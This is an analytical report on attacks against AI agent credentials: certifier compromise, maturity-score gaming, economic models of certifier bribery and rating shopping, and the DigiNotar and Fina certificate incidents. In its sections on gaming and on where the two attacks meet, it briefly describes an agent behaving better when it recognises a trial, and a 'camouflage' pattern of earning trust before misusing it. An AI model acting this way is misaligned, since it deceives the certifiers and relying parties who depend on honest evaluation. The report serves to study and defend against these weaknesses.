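# Attacks on AI credentials: compromised certifiers and gamed maturity scores

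## AI credentials, the bodies that issue them, and the two attacks

An AI credential is a signed statement that an AI system, or the organisation running it, has passed an examination or reached a certain level of trust. The certifier, a body that others recognise, examines the applicant and signs the result. Anyone deciding about access, money or trust can then read the statement instead of repeating the examination. Websites, factories and company accounts have been certified this way for decades. The practice now extends to AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks and can therefore place orders, change files or move money.

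Two kinds of attack can make an AI credential worthless. In certifier compromise, an attacker obtains a false credential in a recognised certifier's name by stealing its signing keys, corrupting it or deceiving it. In maturity gaming, the certifier works honestly, but the attacker inflates the score or record it measures without the quality that the score or record is meant to reflect. Neither name is an established term, though both problems are familiar from older kinds of certification.

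### One credential from application to revocation

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent that orders parts and supplies on an online marketplace. The marketplace lets the agent spend up to $100 per order without human approval, and the manufacturer wants that limit raised to $10,000. The marketplace does not want to assess the agent itself, so it asks for a credential.

The manufacturer and its agent are the holder, the party the credential describes. The marketplace is the relying party. The certifier, which technical standards call the issuer, stands between them, and an accreditor decides who may act as a certifier.

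The manufacturer's application describes the agent's underlying model, the tools it can use, and the setting it works in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes that the applicant also submit a working copy of the agent for private testing and a written argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves as claimed.

The invented certifier then examines the agent under a published rule. The agent's logs must show 500 purchases in a row without an error, and it must score at least 90 out of 100 in a trial with simulated suppliers, some of them dishonest. Those two numbers are the maturity metric, and the resulting grade, "fit to spend up to $10,000 per order", is the maturity level. A real examiner might check other things as well. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that confirms who controls the agent, looks for a hidden watermark in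 its text to identify its language model, sends test queries to every tool on the agent's list, and then runs a standard benchmark.

If the agent passes, the certifier signs the text of the credential with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true or that the signer was the certifier. Nearly every attack that doesn't break the underlying mathematics exploits one of those two limits.

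The agent then presents the credential with its next large order. In the AgentDID design, the relying party sends a fresh random number and the holder signs the credential together with that number, so a thief who has copied the credential but lacks the holder's key can't use it. The relying party checks this signature, confirms that the certifier is on its trusted list, and checks the certifier's signature. It also confirms that the credential is for this agent and hasn't expired. The checks pass, so the marketplace raises the agent's order limit to a hundred times the old one.

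Revocation is the withdrawal of a credential before it expires. The certifier should revoke the credential if the agent starts paying a fake supplier or the manufacturer swaps the model, and the marketplace has to learn of it in time. This stage gets the least attention. Xu and colleagues' list of checks ends with the expiry date and doesn't include checking whether the certifier has revoked the credential. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) count revocation among the basic jobs of any certification system in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, along with making and verifying certificates, but don't say when it should happen. Feng and colleagues rely on renewal. A new tool or working environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then repeat the procedure, with a shorter review if the change is small.

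Credentialing is also harder for AI agents than for websites or factories, because an operator can run many copies of the same model at once and the same input can produce different outputs. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, conclude that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. They reviewed about 80 sources on agent identity and found no single standard that covers the whole life cycle.

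### Credentials in use and credentials on paper

AIUC-1 is the main certificate now in use for individual agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), AIUC looks for gaps in the applicant's policies and safeguards, helps to close them, and runs adversarial tests on the agent. An auditor then examines the evidence. Most applicants need four to eight weeks. Schellman was the first auditing firm that AIUC authorised for this work. Under the arrangement that Schellman (2026) announced in February, the auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests, repeats them every quarter, and issues the certificate.

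Companies already hold and use these certificates. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced one for its agents in May. According to the same announcement, its platform supports AIUC-1 audits, so a certificate holder also supplies tools to the people who audit certificate holders. Insurers now rely on the certificates too. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), the voice-AI company ElevenLabs went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks, and insurers then offered a policy covering what its agents do.

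Credentials are presented more simply here than in the cryptographic designs. Certified companies get a report and a badge, which Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* suggests putting in a trust centre, a website footer or sales material. The badge has no signature to check, so a public register is useful. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs one called STAR, with an AI branch called STAR for AI, and lets companies add an AIUC-1 certification to their entry. The alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* is a current example, for a sales-coaching tool. The alliance publishes these entries, but AIUC and its auditors do the examining.

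Certification to ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, is older than AIUC-1 and assesses that management rather than any one agent. It uses the conventional chain of trust, with a separate accreditor above the certifiers. ANAB, an American accreditation board, granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation in September 2024, according to the auditing firm Sensiba. Since July 2025, the certifiers have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

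Under AIUC-1, the accreditor and the certifier are the same company. The security executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs, which governs the widely used SOC 2 security reports, partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, but a partnership doesn't by itself put an outside accreditor above AIUC.

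The remaining schemes are prototypes or proposals. AgentDID puts a test score inside a verifiable credential, a format published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Its sample credential lists a score of 0.785 on AgentBench, a benchmark for agents, with the test version and a link to the full report. Xu and colleagues ran the system on a test network of the Ethereum blockchain, where operations took seconds and cost less than a dollar, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle to its use. The autonomy certificates of Feng and colleagues exist only as a design. Government institutes, non-profits or companies could issue them, and each certificate would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate.

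### Three things that go by the name of maturity

In the published ladders, "maturity" covers three different qualities. A relying party that confuses them can trust the wrong agent even without an attack.

A certificate can cover an agent's level of autonomy, which Feng and colleagues define as the extent to which the agent is designed to operate without its user. The developer chooses this level separately from the agent's ability, so even a strong agent can be designed to ask before every step. They propose measuring the level by running the agent alone on a set of tasks, then adding help from a user in rounds until it reaches a pass mark. The less help it needs, the higher its level. Their certificate sets a maximum level because a higher level is not a better score.

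*Governing AI Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026) grades an organisation's governance by how well it keeps track of its agents and the access keys they use. The purchasing agent's manufacturer could get the top grade even if the agent chooses suppliers badly.

Another kind of credential is a record built up over time, such as the 500 clean purchases. Real ladders based on such records are hard to find. The nearest is a seven-step readiness scale in Accenture's *Agent Maturity*, which follows an agent from concept to use in regulated industries. It isn't strictly a track record, since no step requires a number of clean tasks or a length of service. A true record ladder needs a promotion rule that grants an agent more authority based on its count of clean tasks.

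| Ladder | What it grades | Steps, from lowest to highest | What decides the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | An agent's autonomy | User as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer | How much the user takes part |
| Borah | An organisation's control over its agents' identities | Untracked, discovered, contextualized, right-sized, governed | Inventory, ownership, permissions, revocation |
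| Accenture | An agent's progress towards demanding use | Concept, prototype, trusted agent huddle, pilot, general production, customer-facing production, regulated production | How finished the agent is and where it runs |

Accenture's sample certificate, still in development, shows how easily the meanings of "maturity" can be confused. It gives an AI investment adviser maturity level 3 of 5 and the best security grade. The maturity level measures autonomy, and the readiness line further down limits the agent to experimental settings, but a hurried reader would take it for a fairly seasoned system. Accenture also calls level 5 "the highest maturity", while drawing on the work of Feng and colleagues, who insist that more autonomy doesn't mean a better agent. An AI model sets the level by using the agent's metadata to answer a yes/no questionnaire.

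### Certifier compromise

Stealing the keys requires no cooperation from the certifier. The attacker copies the private key, or gains control of the machine that signs credentials, and produces a credential for the purchasing agent that passes every check at the marketplace, even though nobody has examined the agent.

In a corruption attack, the people in charge of a certifier sign a credential for a bribe or to keep a client, either knowing that the agent failed or without having checked. Critics accuse Delve, a compliance start-up, of selling reports, which would be an example of corruption if true.

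In a deception attack, the manufacturer tricks an honest certifier whose keys are secure. The manufacturer either submits forged purchase logs or submits one agent for the trial and runs a different one on the marketplace.

Cryptography offers little help against any of this. Xu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls the network and any number of agents has only a negligible chance of getting an honest relying party to accept a forged identity or state. But the proof explicitly assumes that the issuer does its job correctly, so the guarantee doesn't apply when the issuer fails to.

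Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers may be incompetent, may be captured (come to serve those they examine), or may fail to do any useful checking. Their example is TRUSTe (later TrustArc), which certified websites' privacy policies, often without making any checks. One study they cite found the certified sites significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones. A certifier that doesn't check is the easiest kind to deceive, even though its laziness isn't itself an attack, and applicants with something to hide have the most reason to choose it.

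### Maturity gaming

Suppose now that the certifier's keys are safe, its staff take no bribes and its logs are genuine. The agent really has made 500 purchases in a row without an error, but the manufacturer achieved this by breaking its usual orders into hundreds of tiny ones, each for a box of screws from the same reliable supplier. The count is correct, but it is almost no evidence of how the agent would handle a $10,000 order for machinery from a supplier it has never dealt with. The trial has the same weakness, because a correctly recorded score of 93 is still misleading if the manufacturer tuned the agent on old copies of the test.

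A worse variety is the camouflage attack, in which the holder behaves well until its score is high enough, then misuses the trust it brings. At the old limit, 500 purchases cost the manufacturer at most $50,000, and it keeps the goods. Five fraudulent orders at the new limit are also worth $50,000.

Companies can game a maturity score without meaning to. Borah observes that they like to report the share of their agents listed in an inventory, which can be 100% even when shutting off a stolen access key takes weeks. Companies also tend to claim the fourth of the five stages because they have bought a secure store for their keys, but the store doesn't limit what an agent with a key can reach. Borah would rather measure the time between the theft of a key and the moment it stops working, because that time can't be short unless everything else works too. This looks like a much better measure,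 though the result still depends on who runs the drill and whether the staff know it is coming.

The AgentDID proof cannot represent maturity gaming because it defines readiness as behaviour that an outsider can observe. Before an interaction, the relying party may send the agent a small task to check whether it is ready, and an agent that completes the task is ready by definition. In practice, an agent can pass the task without being fit for the work, and maturity gaming exploits that difference.

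One way to tell the two attacks apart is to have a second, honest examiner repeat the same measurement. If the certifier was corrupt or someone stole its keys, the second examiner finds that no trial took place or that the agent scored 60. The examiner will also detect forged logs if they ask the suppliers. If the metric was gamed, the second examiner finds the same 500 purchases and the same score of 93. A back-check, an independent inspection of a sample of cases that a certifier has already judged, can therefore expose a bad certifier but will miss a gamed score unless the second examiner measures something different. Improving the trial, however, does not help against a stolen key.

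### Where the two attacks meet

Deceiving a certifier means giving it false evidence, while gaming its metric means raising the score with true evidence. Forging logs and swapping the agent before the trial are both deception. Padding logs is gaming, and so is an agent recognising the trial and behaving better until it ends, because the agent did earn its score. All four look alike to the marketplace because each produces a valid signature on an agent that shouldn't have $10,000 to spend.

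The credential's wording also affects whether gaming makes it false. "500 clean purchases and a score of 93" remains true even if the score was gamed, while "fit to spend $10,000" doesn't. Chan and colleagues want certificates to contain only claims that somebody can feasibly know, which supports the narrower wording. That wording keeps the certifier truthful, but it leaves the marketplace to decide what spending limit the score justifies, and the marketplace asked for a credential to avoid making that judgement.

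A certifier under commercial pressure can make its certificate easier to game without signing anything false. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the applicant decides which agent, tools and data flows the audit covers. The applicant also picks the auditor, and documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls. Auditors compete for repeat business, and they can win it by accepting a narrow scope and well-prepared documents. AIUC also helps applicants close gaps before the test, which raises a similar question, since real improvement and coaching for the test can produce the same result. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would fall on their own insurance business. That gives AIUC a real incentive to be strict, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears, and according to its ElevenLabs announcement,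 "leading insurers" offer the cover.

A camouflage attack can also target the accreditor that approves auditors. Sensiba holds provisional accreditation for AIUC-1 while it undergoes a witness audit, in which it is observed at work, and becomes fully accredited once that audit is complete. Nothing suggests that Sensiba would behave differently afterwards, but some auditor could be thorough while the accreditor watches and rush its audits later. The result would be a recognised certifier that signs false credentials.

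## Economic models of a certifier that can be bribed or pressured

A certifier that sells a false credential collects the bribe at once and may pay for it later. Call the bribe b, the chance of detection q, the future business that the certifier would lose V, and the penalty P. The expected cost of selling is q(V + P), so a certifier that cares only about money refuses any bribe for which

b < q(V + P).

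A certifier with $2 million of future business and a possible penalty of $0.5 million stands to lose $2.5 million if caught. If the chance of detection is 2%, the break-even bribe is 2% of that, or $50,000. At 10% it is $250,000. The manufacturer with the purchasing agent could steal $50,000 in five fraudulent orders at its new limit, so at 2% a sixth order is enough to make a false credential profitable for both sides. At 10% the manufacturer would have to plan on more than 25 orders. If the chance of detection stayed at 2%, the penalty would have to rise from $0.5 million to $10.5 million to give the same protection as a 10% chance, and many young companies couldn't pay that.

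The formula leaves out a lot, and most of the omissions make bribery look less attractive than it is. For example, a certifier that signs without looking also saves the cost of the examination. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) mentions a German case from January 2002, when the government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE (mad cow disease). The main explanation was cost-cutting at the laboratory.

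A certifier can also lose its reputation only once, so the break-even bribe per credential falls as it sells more false ones. If it sells 20 before any is exposed, each with an independent 10% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 88%, and the break-even bribe per credential falls from $250,000 to about $110,000. Honest certifiers make mistakes too, and some lose business over them. If an honest certifier has a 4% risk of losing its reputation this way, taking a bribe at q = 10% adds only six percentage points of risk, and the break-even bribe for a single credential falls to $150,000.

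Finally, the formula treats the certifier as one person. An employee who signs for $50,000 risks a job and perhaps a career, but not the $2 million of business that the firm would lose. An assessor can therefore have good reason to accept a bribe that the firm would refuse.

### Future business as the deterrent

Strausz derives V from a model in which a new seller arrives each period with one item. Its quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the seller knows it. Buyers pay what they expect the item to be worth, so without a certifier every item sells for 1/2. The certifier can measure the quality exactly and publish it for a fee. It can also offer the seller a top grade in return for a bribe before measuring the item. Buyers learn the true quality when they use the item, and after one false grade they never trust that certifier again.

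Suppose examinations cost nothing and the certifier charges 1/4, the fee a monopolist would set. Sellers with a quality above 1/2 then buy certificates, and the rest sell uncertified for 1/4, their average quality. An uncertified seller could sell for 1 with a false top grade, so it would pay a bribe of up to 3/4. The certifier's average honest profit is 1/8 per period, and it stays honest only if its discounted future profit is at least six times that amount. This assumes that false grades are always detected and that there is no penalty. If buyers noticed a false grade only 2% of the time, the certifier would need 300 periods' worth of profit at stake instead of six.

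In this model, a certifier needs a high fee to stay honest, because one that earns nothing on each job has no future profit to lose. Strausz finds that the safest fee is above the monopoly price. A higher fee leaves better items uncertified, which raises the price of uncertified items and reduces the gain from a false grade. The effect is tiny, though. In the example, the certifier has to value next period's profit at no less than 85.7% of this period's under the monopoly fee, and 85.4% under the safest one. How easily the seller can transfer the bribe matters far more. If each dollar of bribe is worth only 20 cents to the certifier, 54.5% is enough. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, was allegedly paid in this indirect way, through lucrative side contracts rather than cash.

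A certifier that takes a bribe from one client risks losing all its clients if it is exposed. Honest certification is therefore easier to sustain when a single certifier has the whole market, and Strausz concludes that price competition pushes the market towards monopoly. In the opening example, suppose four certifiers split the $2 million of business equally and each still faces the $0.5 million penalty. At 2% detection, the break-even bribe falls from $50,000 to $20,000. The same logic explains why sellers use outside certifiers. A certifier that serves as few as three sellers in turn can be credible even when buyers couldn't trust any seller's own claims.

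### How much the certifier chooses to reveal

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that doesn't take bribes but decides what to publish. In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the surplus.

In the market just described, a certifier that publishes exact quality earns at most 1/8 per period. It could earn about four times as much by giving every applicant the same certificate, which would tell buyers nothing about quality. If buyers assume that an item without a certificate is worthless, every seller needs one. Certified items then sell for the average value, 1/2, and the certifier can charge almost all of it.

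Lizzeri also finds that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. This is compatible with the case for a monopoly because the result doesn't involve bribery. But a regulator who adds certifiers to make credentials more informative may also make them less trustworthy.

Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier that reveals less precise information is harder to capture, because it has less to sell. In the example, a false exact grade was worth up to 3/4. If the certifier told buyers only that an item was in the upper half, certified items would sell for 3/4 and uncertified ones for 1/4, so a false pass would be worth 1/2. A plain pass badge on an AI agent may therefore protect against bribery, or it may just be the most profitable thing to sell, and nobody can tell which from the badge.

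The profit motive also affects how much a certifier tests. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) models sellers who only partly know the quality of what they sell. The certifier can screen sellers by designing a menu of certificates that leads them to reveal what they know, and it can collect new data on quality. A profit-maximising monopolist uses the sellers' own knowledge as much as possible and limits new data collection, because it can keep all of the value that screening creates. This is a problem for AI credentials because developers often don't know how an agent will behave in an unfamiliar setting, so relying parties need new data most.

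### Shopping for a favourable rating

In the models so far, each seller deals with a single certifier. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) lets the issuer of a security collect several ratings and publish only the best. Every rating agency in the model is honest and right on average, yet the published ratings are too high. Agencies disagree more about complex assets, so the highest of several ratings exceeds the true value by more, and issuers gain more from shopping. Adding agencies makes the bias worse.

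The purchasing agent needs 90 points out of 100 to pass. Suppose its true score is 85, and each honest certifier's result varies around that figure with a standard deviation of 5 points. One certifier would pass it 16% of the time. A manufacturer that can try three certifiers and hide the failures would get a pass 40% of the time, or 58% with five certifiers. Requiring all three certifiers to pass the agent would cut the chance to 0.4%. If results varied by only 1 point, trying several certifiers would barely help the manufacturer. Agent tests are unlikely to be that precise, since the same input can produce different outputs.

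In *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009), the agencies can lie as well. An agency may understate credit risk to win business, issuers buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. Agencies inflate ratings more when there are more naive investors or when they expect less damage to their reputation, and both conditions are more likely in a boom. Because issuers shop for ratings, investors are worse off with two agencies than with one, even if competition doesn't change how the agencies rate. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) finds that competition also makes agencies more prone to inflate ratings.

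A marketplace whose software raises the spending limit for any valid credential is a naive investor in this sense. A human analyst might discount a rating from a lax agency, but the software gives every certifier on its trusted list the same weight unless it is programmed otherwise.

Bolton and colleagues propose that clients pay before the agency offers them a rating, and that agencies disclose every rating they produce. Disclosure would stop clients from hiding poor ratings. Payment up front removes the agency's financial reward for giving a good rating. But Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, point out that weak clients won't pay a high flat fee for a certificate that exposes them, so a profit-maximising certifier makes its grades less precise until all clients find the fee worthwhile. The certifier earns as much as before, but buyers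 learn less. A standard that fixes what the certificate must reveal would prevent this.

Stahl and Strausz (2012), in *Certification in Concentrated Markets*, argue against having the relying party commission the examination, though this may look like a simpler remedy. They reason that a seller who volunteers for an examination signals something about the product, while an examination ordered by the buyer is only an inspection. Their argument does not rest on corruption, so experiments that change who pays the auditor are better evidence on honesty.

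### Bribes, fees, shopping and the standard itself

A bribe pays for a particular false credential, but a client can also pressure a certifier that depends on its fees, without any such deal, if it can leave. Suppose a certifier has n equally valuable clients, and one will go elsewhere unless the certifier passes it. If the certifier refuses, it loses that client. If it gives in, it has a probability q of being caught and losing all n. Ignoring penalties, it refuses only if qn is greater than 1, which requires more than 50 clients if the chance of detection is 2%, or more than 10 if it is 10%. A new certifier with eight clients would give in at either rate.

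Selling extra services to all clients doesn't change this result, because it raises the value of the one client and of the whole clientele in the same proportion. It does help against an outright bribe, because the certifier then has more future income to lose. Strausz therefore worries that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which separated auditing from consulting in the United States, gives auditors less reason to stay honest by reducing their future income. This objection is weaker where the consulting contract is itself the bribe, as in the allegations against Andersen, because the ban also removes the bribe.

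None of these models covers capture of the standard, in which applicants influence the rules so that weak agents pass honestly. Lizzeri's comes closest because its certifier decides what counts as a pass, although it does so for its own profit and not under a client's influence. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes certificates that misdescribe the thing certified (symbol-substance decoupling) from criteria that are properly enforced but don't achieve the scheme's purpose (means-ends decoupling). Bribery and fee pressure lead to the first problem, while capture of the standard leads to the second. The penalty term q(V + P) doesn't deter capture because the certificates are accurate, so there is no false credential to detect.

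| Pressure | Must a certifier be dishonest? | Model that covers it | What helps in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | Yes | Strausz | Large future profits, concentrated in one certifier |
| Dependence on fees | Yes | Bolton and colleagues; Camanho and colleagues | A higher cost to reputation; payment up front |
| Rating shopping | No | Skreta and Veldkamp; Bolton and colleagues | Disclosure of every rating |
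| Capture of the standard | No | None of these | Not modelled |

### Whether reputation keeps AI certifiers honest

Certifiers usually reply that their business depends on their reputation, so they would be foolish to risk it. This argument has some support, since Strausz notes that documented cases of capture are fairly rare and that Andersen lost its credibility and went bankrupt after Enron. But documented cases would also be rare if capture were rarely detected. *The financial crisis and the credit rating agencies: the failure of reputation* (Miele, 2014) surveys reputation models to explain how the agencies behaved in the crisis.

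Reputation works only if relying parties see failures, trace them to the certifier, and learn of them soon enough to matter. AI credentials meet these conditions unevenly.

If a purchasing agent pays a fake supplier, somebody will notice the loss, but other qualities of an AI system are much harder to observe. According to Cihon and colleagues, outsiders can recognise bias only from repeated observation or at great cost, and without inside information they can't establish at all how secure a system is or how extensively its developer tested it. An organised third party can collect the observations that a single user lacks, but that third party is normally the certifier, so this doesn't help when the certifier itself is under suspicion.

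Even ordinary errors take time to interpret. Suppose an agent is certified as having an error rate of 1%, but its real rate is 3%. A marketplace that complains after three errors in 100 orders would catch 58% of such agents, but it would also wrongly accuse 8% of agents whose real rate is 1%.

The certifier's name is in the signed credential or on the badge, but blame for a failure is harder to assign. The certifier can say that the developer changed the model, that the task was outside the scope, that the applicant submitted false logs, or that an agent with a score of 93 is bound to fail sometimes. Any of these may be true. Under AIUC-1, the auditor and AIUC split the work, so each can also blame the other. A link to the full test report, as in AgentDID's sample credential, makes some of these excuses easier to check. Insurance avoids the problem to the extent that AIUC itself bears the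 losses, because AIUC then pays whether or not anyone can show that its examination was at fault.

How soon a failure is discovered depends on its kind. Fraudulent orders may show up within weeks, whereas a security hole can stay hidden until someone uses it. At a discount rate of 30% a year, which isn't extreme for a start-up, a loss of $2.5 million three years away is worth about $1.1 million today. With a 10% chance of detection, the break-even bribe then falls from $250,000 to about $114,000. The future loss deters founders even less if they expect to sell the company before the scandal breaks.

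Even a scandal that breaks quickly and can be traced to the certifier does little to deter misconduct if the certifier's customers stay. Barnett, in *Intermediaries revisited*, argues that reputation will fail to deter certifiers "to some substantial extent" as long as switching is costly. A marketplace that drops a certifier must either have all the agents that certifier approved examined again or cut their limits, so it may prefer to accept an apology. This weakens the argument that one large certifier is safer because it has the most to lose, since it is also the hardest to drop.

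In *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, Bouvard and Levy find that a monopolist certifier's profit can rise and then fall as its reputation for accuracy grows, because accuracy attracts good applicants but sometimes drives weak ones away. Adding a second certifier improves discipline if each applicant uses only one certifier, but can weaken it if applicants collect several certificates.

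Where reputation is a weak deterrent, penalties matter more, and their effect depends on who pays them. Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, in *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, find that when organisations need certification almost regardless of its price, making certifiers more liable for mistakes reduces outsiders' trust. Making organisations liable for their own false statements strongly deters such statements and increases trust.

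That need may well grow for AI agents. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that a platform should not be able to refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but could still refuse an uncertified one. The rule would protect honest developers from arbitrary exclusion, but it would also make a false credential worth more, so applicants could offer larger bribes.

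## Case reports of certifiers hacked, deceived or accused of selling reports

An honest certifier can still issue false credentials if someone breaks into its computers or shows it false evidence. The most thoroughly investigated break-in was at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites until 2011.

### DigiNotar, 2011

A website certificate tells a browser that it has reached the real site. DigiNotar issued these certificates, as well as electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones and certificates for Dutch government services. It charged about a thousand euros per certificate, according to a comment by Daniel Veditz of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, under Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011). In Strausz's model, high fees keep a certifier honest because it has more to lose, but high fees don't keep intruders out.

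*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the final report of the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, which investigated the break-in. The intruder took over two of DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, moved into the office network, and reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July. Those servers had no direct connection to the internet, so the intruder relayed traffic through other machines in the company. The intruder first tried to issue a certificate on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July.

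DigiNotar kept its private keys in a separate hardware device, and someone had to activate each one with a smartcard. While a key was active, the certificate servers could sign with it, and the intruder controlled all eight servers, so he or she didn't need to copy a key out of the device. Some keys were evidently active for long periods, since the servers automatically signed lists of revoked certificates, which required an active key. Fox-IT could clear only one of DigiNotar's signing authorities, the one for retail card payments, because its smartcard had reportedly been in a vault throughout.

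DigiNotar's basic security was poor. According to SiliconANGLE's (2011) summary of Fox-IT's interim report, a single administrator account could control every certificate server, the administrator password was easy to guess, and the public servers ran outdated software. DigiNotar nevertheless held a credential of sorts. According to Hoogstraaten and colleagues, the Dutch telecoms regulator had registered it as an issuer of legally binding signatures and ended that registration only on 14 September 2011.

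DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, when a routine test that had stopped working was restored and showed that the certificates issued by the servers didn't match the office's records. Staff revoked the false certificates they could find, and the company hired outside security experts. The intruder created another 124 certificates the next day. By the end of July DigiNotar believed it had contained the problem, and it hadn't told the browser makers. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also criticises the company for not immediately reporting the attack to customers or government authorities.

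DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered every address under google.com. From early August, somebody used this certificate on a large scale to impersonate Google to people in Iran, and could probably read their email and steal their passwords. Browsers checked whether the certificate was still valid by querying DigiNotar's status server, which followed the standard practice of the time and reported any certificate it had no record of as good. The server sent that response 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of people, since several people can share an address and some older browsers never made the check.

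On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning he had received from Google's Chrome browser, which made an extra check on Google's own certificates. DigiNotar revoked the false Google certificate the next day, 50 days after the intruder had created it and 41 days after the company had found the first false certificates.

On 1 September DigiNotar reversed the rule on its status server, so that it reported every certificate missing from the company's records as revoked. The same choice arises with AI credentials. If the marketplace asks whether a certifier has revoked the purchasing agent's credential, the certifier can truthfully answer no even if an intruder made the credential. The marketplace should ask whether the certifier issued the credential, and the certifier needs records that an intruder on its signing machines can't alter.

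DigiNotar had no such records. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, but the logs were on servers that the intruder controlled, and there were signs of tampering. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore conclude that the absence of suspicious entries proved nothing. The software may also have been able to produce a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one. Nobody could tell the genuine certificates from the false ones, so honest customers had to lose theirs too.

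Mozilla permanently removed DigiNotar from its list of trusted certifiers. It gave three reasons: DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using some of them. Mozilla at first made an exception for the Dutch government's certificates because the government's computer emergency team believed the intruder hadn't reached them. The government withdrew that assessment after an audit, and Mozilla then ended the exception.

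Even after removing DigiNotar from their trusted lists, browsers could still have accepted its certificates if another trusted certifier had vouched for it. Mozilla (2011) closed this gap on 6 September by marking DigiNotar's certificates as explicitly distrusted. A marketplace that drops an AI certifier could leave the same gap if it deletes the name from its trusted list but still accepts credentials through another body that recognises that certifier.

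DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September, but its certificates stayed in use longer. Although the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust on 3 September, the government certificates and legally binding signatures were not revoked until 28 September, and most of the rest not until 1 November. Even then, the Dutch tax administration kept using some certificates with extra security measures and accepted the remaining risk. These delays fit Barnett's point about switching costs, since even a widely distrusted certifier is hard to replace quickly.

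Another certifier, Comodo, had been broken into in March 2011, and Fox-IT found the same intruder's signature in a script at DigiNotar. Mozilla kept Comodo in Firefox, explaining that it had detected the false certificates, contained them and reported them immediately. Several readers who commented on Mozilla's post found this too lenient, and one suspected that Comodo was too big to drop. Another replied that removing a certifier that had reported its break-in would encourage others to hide theirs. That seems right, and it is a reason to make the penalty depend on how a certifier handles a break-in as well as on whether one happens. But Comodo was both larger than DigiNotar and quicker to report, so comparing the two cases can't show how much Comodo's size helped.

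### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

A certifier can also issue a false credential with no known attacker involved. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certifier, issued twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025 without permission from Cloudflare, which uses the address.

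Millions of devices use the service at 1.1.1.1 to turn website names into numerical addresses, so anyone impersonating it could send them to the wrong sites. Unmitigated Risk (2025) explains that devices contact this address before they set up other secure connections, which makes a false certificate for it unusually valuable. To use one, an attacker would also need the matching private key, a way to intercept the traffic, and victims whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla didn't.

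Fina said that the certificates were for internal testing and that somebody had entered the wrong addresses. The certificates partly support this, since they name a fictional company, TEST D.D., and mostly unregistered websites. Fina also said that the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare couldn't verify that. It found no evidence of misuse, but says it can't reliably detect some kinds of interception.

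Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within about half an hour, one in under a minute. The other seven stayed valid for periods ranging from nine days to more than three months. Somebody at Fina presumably noticed at least some of the mistakes, yet the company repeated them, and no outsider reported the problem for a year and a half.

The discovery depended on transparency logs, which are public records of issued certificates. Browsers generally require certificates to appear in such a log, but most software that uses 1.1.1.1 does not. Fina had logged the certificates anyway, which is why Cloudflare calls the detection lucky.

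Cloudflare runs a service that monitors these logs for its customers, but it still missed the certificates. Its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses. It also received more notices about its own names than staff could review, so it had left alerts off for some. A post on the forum Hacker News raised the issue on 1 September 2025, and Cloudflare's staff misjudged two private reports over the next two days. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), a public message on a Mozilla mailing list, finally got their attention. Cloudflare replied 34 minutes after its team picked up the message, Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked the last of them by the next morning.

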